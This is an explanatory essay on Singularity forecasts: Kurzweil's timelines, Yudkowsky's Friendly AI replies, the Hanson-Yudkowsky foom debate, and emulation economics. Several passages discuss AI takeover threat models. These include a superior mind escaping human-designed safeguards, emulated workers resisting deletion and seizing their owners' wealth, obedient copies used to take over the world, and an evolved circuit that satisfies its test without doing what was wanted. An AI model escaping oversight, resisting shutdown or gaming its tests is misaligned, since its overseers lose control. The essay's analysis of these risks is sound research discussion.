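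He remembered his early views on danger less accurately. In 2008 he wrote that he had formed his early strategies assuming that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in September 1998 he had doubted that ethical Powers would leave people alive, and in August 1999 he put the chance of benevolence at 50%. He had seen the danger to people but had not considered it a decisive objection.

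He criticised himself most for how slowly he gave up the old view. He conceded first a 10% chance of error and then 20%, which let him avoid reconsidering everything that depended on it. In his 2001 answer to Bill Joy, he repeated arguments against regulation that he had formed when he thought faster AI could only be good. In 2008 he still thought those arguments were more or less correct about the harm regulation would do, but he now considered his old hopes for science and private industry equally misguided.

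## Kurzweil's predictions and the Friendly AI reply

By 2004 Yudkowsky believed that people had to work out how to choose a superintelligence's goals before anyone built one. Ray Kurzweil, whose books reached far more readers than the Extropians list, expected ordinary technological progress to solve most of this problem. He thought people would gradually merge with their machines and become the superintelligence themselves. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045.

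### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to make the next, and he counted technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first steps of life took billions of years and the first tools took tens of thousands, while the World Wide Web appeared within a decade.

Kurzweil knew that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he thought a new technology would take over each time. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was by his count the fifth such stage in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that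 computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years, and was now doubling every year.

Kurzweil explained the shrinking intervals with a small model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount people spend on computing. Better knowledge gives better computers, and computers help to produce knowledge:

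*V* = *aW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*

If spending stays constant, computing power doubles at regular intervals. If spending also grows exponentially, the intervals get shorter. The curve he fitted to the data gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in any year:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this formula the doubling time was 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and it will be 0.7 years in 2045.

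People objected that nobody can predict inventions. In a question-and-answer piece about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil agreed that nobody could say which company or design would succeed. But he compared technology to a gas, which the laws of thermodynamics describe very reliably as a whole even though the path of any one molecule is unpredictable.

His evidence for computing was good, but he extended the law to progress in general, where it is much harder to measure anything. He thought the overall rate of progress doubled every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure comes from letting each decade run at twice the rate of the one before:

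10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from CITP at Princeton University, questioned what unit Kurzweil was using to measure progress. It argued that he had to be wildly wrong if "progress" meant an advance in knowledge, understanding or well-being. By Kurzweil's reckoning, the fourteen years to 2014 should have brought as much progress as the entire twentieth century. Those years brought the smartphone, but the twentieth century brought antibiotics, aircraft, nuclear weapons and the computer.

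### From brains per dollar to a date

To forecast AI from the growth in computing power, Kurzweil had to estimate how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. He thought simulating every detail inside the neurons would take about 10¹⁹. But if computing power doubles every year, even a thousandfold error shifts the date by only about ten years.

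Kurzweil accepted that hardware was not enough. For the software, he proposed reverse-engineering the brain, which means finding out how each region works and writing programs that do the same job. He thought the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and expected working models of every region by the mid-2020s. He also argued that the brain's design could not be hopelessly complicated, because the compressed human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. For example, the genome encodes the wiring pattern of the cerebellum once, and that pattern is repeated billions of times in the brain.

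This is a fair reason to think the design is short, but a short design may still take people a very long time to find. The research group AI Impacts noticed a related gap in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, its reconstruction of the book's argument. Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but he never converted this into years or compared it with the growth of hardware. So he gave no strong reason why the software should be ready when the hardware was. He was still confident enough to bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing human judges that it is human.

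The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts sets out in steps:

- In the early 2030s $1,000 buys at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. A year's production is then at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶. So each year's new computers match the whole human race.
- By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶. A year's production is then 10³⁵, or a billion times all human intelligence.

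Kurzweil thought the changes of the early 2030s would not be profound enough to count as a Singularity, but a billionfold expansion would be. AI Impacts pointed out that it is unclear why he chose that threshold. If he had chosen a thousandfold expansion, his date could have fallen in the 2030s.

The date also depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2030, the equivalent of a thousand brains. For it to buy 10²⁶ by 2045, computing power per dollar has to double about every eight months. If it doubles only every year, $1,000 will buy that much in 2053, and if it doubles every two years, in about 2076. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, the journalist Kushner asked Kurzweil whether he could be wrong about the Singularity. After a pause, Kurzweil allowed that it might take "a few years longer".

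### Why Kurzweil expected to be safe

Kurzweil pictured superintelligence as an extension of the human mind rather than a machine in a laboratory. He expected blood-cell-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries, first to keep it healthy and then to connect it to computers. The machine part of a person's mind would double in capability every year while the biological part stayed the same, and the machine part would come to predominate in the 2030s. In the first chapter of his book, as published by The Kurzweil Library, he calls all this computing power "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence".

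Kurzweil could call it "our" intelligence because, like Moravec, he thought of a person as a pattern. In *celebrating*, an essay for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he compared himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, though he admitted that a good enough copy of him would share his pattern.

In 2001 Kurzweil briefly considered people who did not want to merge with machines. He thought superhuman intelligences would seem to them like "transcendent servants", who would satisfy their needs using a trivial part of their power. He did not explain why these intelligences would keep serving people who had no power over them.

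Kurzweil discussed Friendly AI by name in the chapter on dangers in *The Singularity Is Near*. He credited Yudkowsky with extensive work on keeping a self-improving AI friendly, and repeated Yudkowsky's warning that people must "get it right the first time" because nobody could recall such an AI. But Kurzweil did not think a technical solution would work. He wrote that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser one has designed.

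Kurzweil proposed a social solution instead. He wanted AI to develop in small steps on an open market, where customers would have to accept each one, because he thought this gave technology the best chance of embodying widespread human values. He expected AI to come from many projects and people to build it into their infrastructure and eventually their bodies, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He thought secret government programmes would make matters worse, and he opposed bans, as Max More had, because they would disarm responsible people. He also wanted people to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society that would shape the machines. He admitted that this sounded vague and was "certainly not foolproof".

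In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) kept the dates of 2029 and 2045. In its summary, the publisher asks how people will navigate the risks of such powerful technology and promises that it will change life "profoundly for the better".

### The reply on timing

Yudkowsky had once based arguments on Moore's law himself, but he later disagreed with Kurzweil about almost everything except the importance of the subject. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer Horgan asked him how their visions differed, and Yudkowsky listed eleven points.

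Yudkowsky thought it "just plain weird" to continue a graph of Moore's law past the year in which it predicts smarter-than-human AI. Human engineers produced the data on the graph, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. Once machines do the research, the researchers' speed is no longer constant, so the old rate of progress is a poor guide to the new one.

Kurzweil could answer that his model already lets computers contribute to knowledge. In the same essay he imagined scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who made a century of progress in an hour. But his formula, under which computing power doubles about every 250 days in 2045, does not include any such change. If researchers by then thought only a thousand times faster than humans, and nothing else held them up, they would do the work of one doubling in about six hours. Factories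 and experiments would hold them up, so the actual doubling time could be almost anywhere between six hours and 250 days, and nobody can work it out by extending a curve that human researchers produced.

This objection weakens the 2045 date more than the 2029 date, because humans would still do most of the research up to 2029. It also makes the sixteen-year gap hard to explain. If machines match human researchers in 2029 and an intelligence explosion follows, the Singularity should arrive well before 2045. If no explosion follows, something must be slowing the machines down, and Kurzweil's curve does not show what it is.

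Whether an intelligence explosion would follow is a separate dispute, on which Yudkowsky gave Horgan some evidence. He argued that if minds became much harder to improve above the human level, chess programs should have shown sharply diminishing returns once they passed the best human players, and they had not. He also noted that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without needing enormously larger brains. Both examples suggest no general barrier at the human level. They are weaker evidence about an AI improving itself, since chess programs do not design their own improvements.

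Yudkowsky also thought nobody could use a graph of hardware to predict when even the first human-level AI would arrive, because "AI is a software problem". The threshold he cared about was when an AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He knew of no graph that measured progress towards it, so he concluded that nobody could know whether it was near or far. In *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), he added that worrying about superintelligence did not require him to think it would come soon.

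Planning for safety required a different kind of estimate from Kurzweil's. The institute's *What is Friendly AI?* observed that a cautious futurist might put AI thirty years away, while a cautious safety researcher should assume that people would need Friendly AI within five years. The two can agree about the probabilities, because the futurist wants the most likely year while the researcher wants to finish before the earliest plausible one.

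People could correctly predict the year AI will arrive and still not know what goals it will have. Yudkowsky argued on his website, as Bostrom had, that a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it starts with, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The goals of the first such mind might therefore determine the future, and if they are bad, building it in 2045 rather than 2029 would only delay the bad outcome.

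### The reply on safety

Merger would protect people only if it happened before someone built a powerful AI separately, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. He told Horgan that it took a century after the first cars before anyone could even begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and that a real car would still be faster. A brain is also hard to attach machinery to. Engineers must keep the patient alive and work with a system that wasn't designed for upgrades, while the builders of a separate AI can start from whatever works best on a computer.

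Kurzweil's own timetable supports this objection. He expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, but he did not expect the machine part of people's minds to predominate until sometime in the 2030s. He also wrote that a computer that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it", because machines calculate faster and can share what they learn. So for some years the most capable minds might be separate machines, and the merger could not keep people safe during that time.

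If the merger does come first, a person's brain and its machine part might start out equally capable. If the machine part's capability then doubles every year, the brain supplies less than a thousandth of the whole after ten years and about a billionth after thirty. Calling the result "us" does not ensure that it keeps human values, because nearly all of its thinking happens in the part that engineers designed. The engineers would still need to know how to make that part share the person's values, which is the problem of Friendly AI. One advantage of merger is that people could make the change slowly and stop if they disliked the results, provided that the change had not altered what they disliked.

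Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that powerful technology does not by itself lead to good outcomes. He told Horgan that good outcomes were possible but would take hard work, which the people in charge might have no immediate incentive to do. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the scenario he expected by default, in which researchers with shallow insights build an AI that can improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable but may also alter its values. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, and whatever values it has by then stay fixed forever. He thought the argument would hold just as well if this took two years instead of a week.

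Kurzweil's book contains a small example of capability without benefit, although he used it to illustrate a programming method. A researcher at the University of Sussex used a program to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design was a simple radio that picked up the hum of a nearby computer, and it worked only at that exact spot on the table. "You must, however, be careful what you ask for," Kurzweil advised. The program had satisfied the test without doing what the researcher wanted, and a more powerful program would only have been better at satisfying the test.

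An open market would catch many faults like this one, because somebody would move the circuit to another table and return it as defective. Markets work less well when a product harms people other than the buyer, or when the fault appears too late to withdraw the product. Kurzweil had agreed with Yudkowsky that a self-improving AI could not be recalled, so his market test was weakest in the case that worried them both.

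Kurzweil's argument against technical safeguards was also too broad. Like Vinge's, it is a good argument against confinement and prohibitions, but Yudkowsky's design did not rely on restraining an unwilling AI. If Kurzweil was right that a superior mind always escapes what inferior minds have given it, it could also escape the values it absorbed from a tolerant society.

But Yudkowsky's default depends on one AI improving itself so quickly that nobody can correct it. If improvement is slow and many projects advance at a similar pace, people get the repeated trials that Kurzweil, like Goertzel, was counting on. Kurzweil did not show that development would happen this way, and his own description of scientists making a century of progress in an hour suggests that at some point it would not.

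### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) tried to sort out the confusion in "Three Major Singularity Schools", which MIRI (2007) dates to 30 September. He gave each school a modest core claim and a bold one:

| School | Core claim | Bold claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
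| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which creates positive feedback | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky |

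The core claims support one another, since accelerating technology could soon produce minds smarter than ours, which could then speed up technology and make the future strange. The bold claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which the event horizon school considers impossible. He is also assuming that these minds will make progress at the old pace, which the intelligence explosion school denies. Those two schools also conflict with each other, because predicting a rapid rise to superintelligence means predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

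The case for Friendly AI fails if nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, because there would then be no reason to prefer one design over another. Yudkowsky illustrated this claim of unpredictability with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still expect it to win, because its programmers built it to win. People might similarly be able to predict the general result of a superintelligence's actions from its goals without being able to predict the actions.

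Vinge had not gone as far as the bold claim. In *What is the Singularity?*, the version of his paper on Kurzweil's website, Vinge (1993) called the Singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded", but he still guessed at what would follow. Kurzweil used the event horizon as an analogy and drew the opposite lesson from it. He noted that physicists can reach conclusions about black holes even though nobody has been inside one.

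Kurzweil does not fit neatly into a single school either. In his questions and answers on the 2005 book, he says the Singularity begins when machines redesign themselves so fast that unenhanced people cannot follow, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. But he dates this explosion from a smooth curve, running together two claims that the schools separate. The schools are therefore more useful for classifying claims than people.

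Yudkowsky complained that people mashed all three meanings into "Singularity paste". He described a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which a reader of some blog post learns only that crazy nerds expect some huge, unspecified event and decides it must be geek religion. He also saw no use in an old Extropian definition of the Singularity as the time when technology advances fastest, just before it slows down, because it gave no reason to care about that moment.

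### Allies under one word

The two camps stayed in contact for about ten years despite these disagreements. On 24 February 2001 J. R. Molloy pasted Kurzweil's summary of his planned book into a message to the Extropians list, where another member had called it "a pretty good essay". That May, Kurzweil's website published the Singularity Institute's introduction to Friendly AI. From 2006 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil spoke regularly. The Summits also brought in outsiders such as Chalmers, who wrote his philosophical paper on the Singularity after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit in New York.

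The alliance let Kurzweil point to people who were working on the danger he admitted he had no firm answer to, and it gave the institute access to a much larger audience. But it also made Yudkowsky look like Kurzweil's follower. Horgan interviewed him in 2008 assuming he was one, and later wrote that the conversation "didn't go well".

By then the word "Singularity" had become a burden to the argument for Friendly AI, which concerned the goals of self-improving software. Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the word had a much narrower meaning when the institute was founded and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He advised readers to forget it and think about minds smarter than human ones. He told Horgan that it was a suitcase word, with too many incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Kushner that the Singularity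 was "a new religion – and a particularly kooky one at that".

Others at the institute made the same choice. Muehlhauser (2012) opened a book chapter on the intelligence explosion by explaining that he would not defend several claims people associated with "singularity". At the end of 2012 the institute transferred the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, and soon afterwards renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

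### The forecasts in 2026

Both men made forecasts that people can now check, although Kurzweil's most important ones have not yet come due:

| Forecast | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a supercomputer performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second | about 2010 | Right, a year late: Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Kurzweil: medicine can overcome most major diseases | 2010s | Wrong |
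| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: effective models of the whole brain | mid-2020s | Not achieved |
| Kurzweil: mature nanotechnology | 2020s | Not achieved, and not close |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Yudkowsky's institute: true AI is possible within ten years | 2011 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology, with 95% confidence | 2020 | Wrong |
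| Yudkowsky in 1996: Singularity | 2021 | Wrong |

Graphics cards that cost $1,000 in 2020 performed a few times 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second, a few hundred times fewer than the 10¹⁶ Kurzweil had predicted for that price. They could do simpler, less precise calculations faster, but still not at 10¹⁶ per second.

Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up much better than the forecasts it rested on. In 2005 a date of 2029 seemed far too early to most researchers. By 2026 AI systems could hold long conversations, write software and do advanced mathematics, and 2029 no longer looked absurd. But nobody built these systems by copying the brain region by region. Companies trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Computing was more expensive than he had forecast, and they compensated by spending far more on it. Kurzweil had allowed for growing expenditure in his 2001 model, and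 he had expected computers to learn by reading. Still, a forecaster who gets the year right but the method wrong has probably been partly lucky, so his success with AI only weakly supports his other dates.

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were worse than Kurzweil's, and he responded by refusing to make more of that kind. That was reasonable if nobody could measure progress towards self-improving AI, but it also protected him from being wrong. He was right that the first powerful AIs would owe little to detailed models of the brain. His remark that AI is a software problem was less accurate, because the learning methods that worked needed huge amounts of computing power before their abilities became clear, so people who watched the hardware had better warning than he expected.

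The order of events so far supports Yudkowsky's view of merger. Many people now use AI every day, much as Kurzweil expected when he wrote that it would become part of civilisation's infrastructure. But the systems run in company-owned data centres, and nobody has robots in their brain capillaries. If one of these systems reaches human level by 2029, it will be a separate machine, and people will have to rely on whatever goals its makers have managed to give it.

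## If uploads come first: Hanson's economy of copied minds and the safety of brain emulation

Kurzweil expected people to become superintelligent by adding machinery to their brains. Robin Hanson thought it fairly likely that somebody would first copy a whole brain into a computer, without understanding how it produced intelligence. He worked out the consequences in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 essay in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*. As an economist, he focused mainly on how the copies would affect population and wages.

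### Copying without understanding

Hanson compared uploading to porting a program, or moving it to a different kind of computer. A programmer can port software without understanding it, provided he knows the language it is written in. The brain's equivalent of that language is the behaviour of its small parts, such as cells and the synapses that connect them. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of part responds to signals, and a scan that recorded every part, its state and its connections. If the simulated parts behaved like the real ones, the whole simulation should act like the original person.

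Programmers who write an AI from scratch need to understand how a mind works, while those who port a brain to a computer do not. Hanson thought writing a mind might be one of the hardest design problems ever, so computers might match the brain's power long before anyone could do it. The rest of his argument depends on this gap, because an upload is worth a lot of money only while no cheaper program can do human work.

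He expected failures on the way. A brain model that was almost good enough but got some detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

### What cheap copies do to wages

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. The copy would need no childhood or law school, and it could borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. Even if most uploads refused such offers, a few willing ones could each supply any number of lawyers.

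Suppose that running a copy costs $10,000 a year, including loan repayments, and that clients spend $10 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the price. Human lawyers start out earning $100,000:

| Yearly wage | Lawyers employed | Yearly surplus from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100,000 | $90,000 |
| $50,000 | 200,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | 500,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | 1,000,000 | $0 |

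Copying remains profitable until the wage falls to the cost of running a copy, $10,000. By then there are ten times as many lawyers, and humans who cannot live on that wage have left the profession. If cheaper computers reduce the running cost to $5,000, the wage halves and the number of lawyers doubles.

In practice the wage would stop falling slightly above the running cost, at the lowest income some capable upload would accept for her copies. An upload who insists on $2,000 a year for comforts needs $12,000, so another who is content with $500 can undercut her. Hanson therefore expected natural selection to act on values, because copies inherit their values almost perfectly and their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build computers. The population would soon consist largely of copies of the few people willing to work for the least. They would value life even when it was hard,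 and would mind the deletion of a recent copy little more than forgetting a party where they had drunk too much.

Hanson expected uploads to give up any pleasure that didn't make them more productive in the long run. He did not expect them to become as poor as possible, though, because those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money.

Hanson still argued that almost everyone could gain. Cheap labour raises the value of companies, land and other property, so people who own enough of these can stop working and get richer. But someone who earns $45,000 from a job and $5,000 from investments would need the investment income to rise tenfold to replace the lost wages, and someone without investments would have nothing. Hanson advised people to diversify their wealth in advance. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, although he noted that, counted per copy, the tax would take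 money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. By his argument, the winners could afford to compensate the losers, but he admitted that political systems had often failed to arrange such deals.

Hanson also opposed delaying uploading. He argued that computers would keep improving while politicians held it back, so the first uploads would be fast and cheap to copy from the start. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

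Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses "em" for an emulated person. He describes an economy that doubles every month or so and in which most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but that would be a very long time for ems who think a thousand times faster than humans.

### The debate of 2008

In 1998 Hanson pressed Yudkowsky for evidence that growth would explode. They returned to the subject in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. By Hanson's summary, both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson expected emulations to come first, in two to six decades, while Yudkowsky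 expected AI. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson based his forecast on the history of growth. He counted four earlier jumps to a faster rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He expected another jump within about a century if the pattern held, to an economy that doubled in a week to a month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

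Hanson thought innovators' leads had become smaller because innovations had become easier to copy. Chimpanzees could not acquire the human brain, so humans left them far behind. But people could learn farming from their neighbours, and factory owners could copy other factories. He therefore expected the next jump to spread through the whole economy.

Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team had a large head start and deliberately used its tools to improve them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community as well as a few great insights.

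Yudkowsky looked at the same history and focused on what did the inventing. Natural selection had worked in much the same slow way for billions of years, and all human progress had come from brains that nobody could redesign. An AI that improved its own methods of thought would change that. On this view, Engelbart failed because his team's brains stayed the same while its tools got better.

Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. The threshold, an average of one, corresponds to the Transcend Point of his 1998 model, where an AI's improvements start to sustain themselves. The comparison explains how a sudden change could happen, but it gives no reason to expect that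 an AI will be above the threshold. Yudkowsky accepted that his theory supported only loose, qualitative predictions.

Hanson objected that nobody else had tested this theory, whereas economists had applied theirs to many different cases. He also asked why one AI's discoveries would not spread to others, and why the AI would fight instead of trading. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs shared improved ways of thinking, a person could not install one in his own brain. That is a good reason to think people might fall behind AIs in general, but it does not show that one AI would get far ahead of all the others, which was what the two men disagreed about most.

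Today's AI systems, which are trained on data, match neither man's main scenario. Hanson was apparently wrong that emulations would come first, but several companies have spent enormous sums and stayed fairly close together, much as he expected of a race to build emulations. Nobody has yet seen an AI do all the work of improving itself, so it is still unclear whether such an AI would suddenly pull ahead.

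### Who would control the first emulations?

Hanson also described a race to build emulations. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would find ways to run its emulations more cheaply and then start renting them out.

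Carl Shulman, who later wrote on emulation for the Singularity Institute, replied that the leader could put its emulations to work on improving emulation. He described this with three quantities. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on the design, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Suppose that *e* is proportional to *s*, so that *e* = *ks*. Knowledge then doubles every (ln 2)/(*hk*) years, and ten times as much hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If the doubling time is ten months, a one-year head start puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 2.3. If a government provides ten times as many computers and the doubling time falls to one month, the same head start puts the leader ahead by a factor of 4,096. Diminishing returns would reduce these figures, and leaks would shorten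 the head start.

Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. A firm that uses its own emulations gives up the rent it could have charged for them, so in that sense they cost it as much as they would cost a customer. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that a firm with sole knowledge of a cheap design would get far more out of its research spending than anyone else. He also thought a government would probably take over the firm before it could sell anything. Hanson's point holds once many firms sell emulations, but Shulman worried about the earlier period, when a rival could not buy the secret design with borrowed money.

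They also disagreed about whether emulations would accept their place in the economy. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice working in a Google data centre. A new programming language makes Alice's skills obsolete, and copies of Bob, who knows the language, can do the work for less. The Alices learn that Google will soon delete them all. If they are ordinary people, they will probably resist, and the many other emulations expecting the same fate might join them and seize their owners' wealth. But if they are obedient enough to accept deletion, somebody could use equally obedient copies to take over the world.

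Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old and unproductive. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," he wrote. Owners might also offer obsolete emulations a cheap retirement, perhaps an endless one in a slow virtual world. Or they could fit the emulations' bodies with devices that disable them, introduce replacements gradually so that rebels could not organise, and train only emulations with no history of revolt. These measures might work, but most would control a population that would otherwise rebel, so they support the second half of Shulman's argument.

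Yudkowsky doubted that an economy of emulations would last. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations run hundreds or thousands of times more efficiently. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could do this without driving the emulations mad would understand them well enough to make them more intelligent.

### Copies that would die for one another

In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model and running the model. Since nobody knew how much detail a working model would need, they estimated the computing power required at several levels of detail. They estimated about 10¹⁸ calculations per second if simple model neurons are enough, and about 10²² if the model has to follow the electrical activity within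 each cell. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it would take about 27 years for the computing power for the more detailed model to cost what the simpler model's costs now.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) read the roadmap's estimates as suggesting that emulation might be feasible by mid-century. He argued that the winners in Hanson's competitive market would be superorganisms, his term for groups of related copies whose members would willingly die for the group's aims.

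A superorganism's main advantage would be its freedom to delete members. It could save a worker at her most alert, run a copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times. If productivity tripled and competition pushed pay down to what the work costs the superorganism, an emulation that refused deletion would earn only a third of what it needed to keep running.

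The same method could keep copies loyal. Their makers could test a saved mind thoroughly, staff a police force or army with copies of it, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. Two countries that distrusted each other could use mixed teams of such copies to inspect everybody for forbidden weapons. Countries could link many such agreements and gradually build a singleton that governed the world.

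Shulman thought the superorganisms would make it easier to stop the ruthless competition that might otherwise strip emulations of everything humans value, but also easier for someone with bad values to take permanent control. He described a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but the attacker loses 90% of its population. Self-interested people would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism could treat the dead as routine deletions and replace them using captured hardware.

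He recommended selecting and training the first emulations for benevolence, because by the time emulations could end the competition among themselves, it might have given them quite inhuman values. In a reply titled *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson saw the paper as another argument for the institute's belief that one powerful mind would soon rule the world.

The argument applies to any intelligent program that people could copy cheaply, not just to brain emulations. Shulman applied it this broadly in a January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

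### Would emulation be safer than AI?

The best reason to prefer emulation is still the one from the 1990s, that a copy of a person keeps that person's human values. A faithful copy of a kind person is kind from the start, even if nobody knows where the brain stores kindness. Den Otter had given up this reason because he thought an upload's ethics might change, so he relied instead on a group uploading at the same time.

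But the copy has to reproduce what makes the person act as she does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. A real emulation would remember the event or know that it had forgotten. Similarly, an imitation of a kind person might behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones.

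Even a faithful copy of a kind person might not stay kind. Yudkowsky expected emulated people to go slowly insane, and Hanson's argument implies that competition would select for unusual values. Inherited values therefore offer the most protection if people copy someone they trust, make few copies and change them slowly.

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation cost $10 million a year to run and computing prices halved every two years, the cost would take about 13 years to fall to $100,000 a year, which would give people time to adjust. If researchers completed the first scan 13 years later, emulations would cost $100,000 a year from the start. Hanson had made a similar argument against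 delay in 1994.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the safety of brain emulation would depend largely on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, and publishing the research openly should then make it safer. But if attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries, and openness might make things worse.

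In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether people who worry about AI should promote emulation. He took seriously the claims that emulations would have human motives, that people would understand their abilities better and that the transition would be slower. But he gave an argument against promoting it, which runs roughly like this:

1. Before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they will learn a good deal about how parts of it work.
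2. AI developers can use that partial knowledge, so the research may produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation.
3. Such an AI could be especially dangerous, because its builders might copy some of the brain's methods without fully understanding them and without copying human motives.
4. If emulation does come first, somebody will probably still build a superintelligent AI later. Humanity then has to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.
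5. Promoting emulation is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the later transition to AI safer by enough to outweigh these added risks.

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *r* the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *a*′ the risk from AI once emulations exist. The total risk with emulation first is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*′

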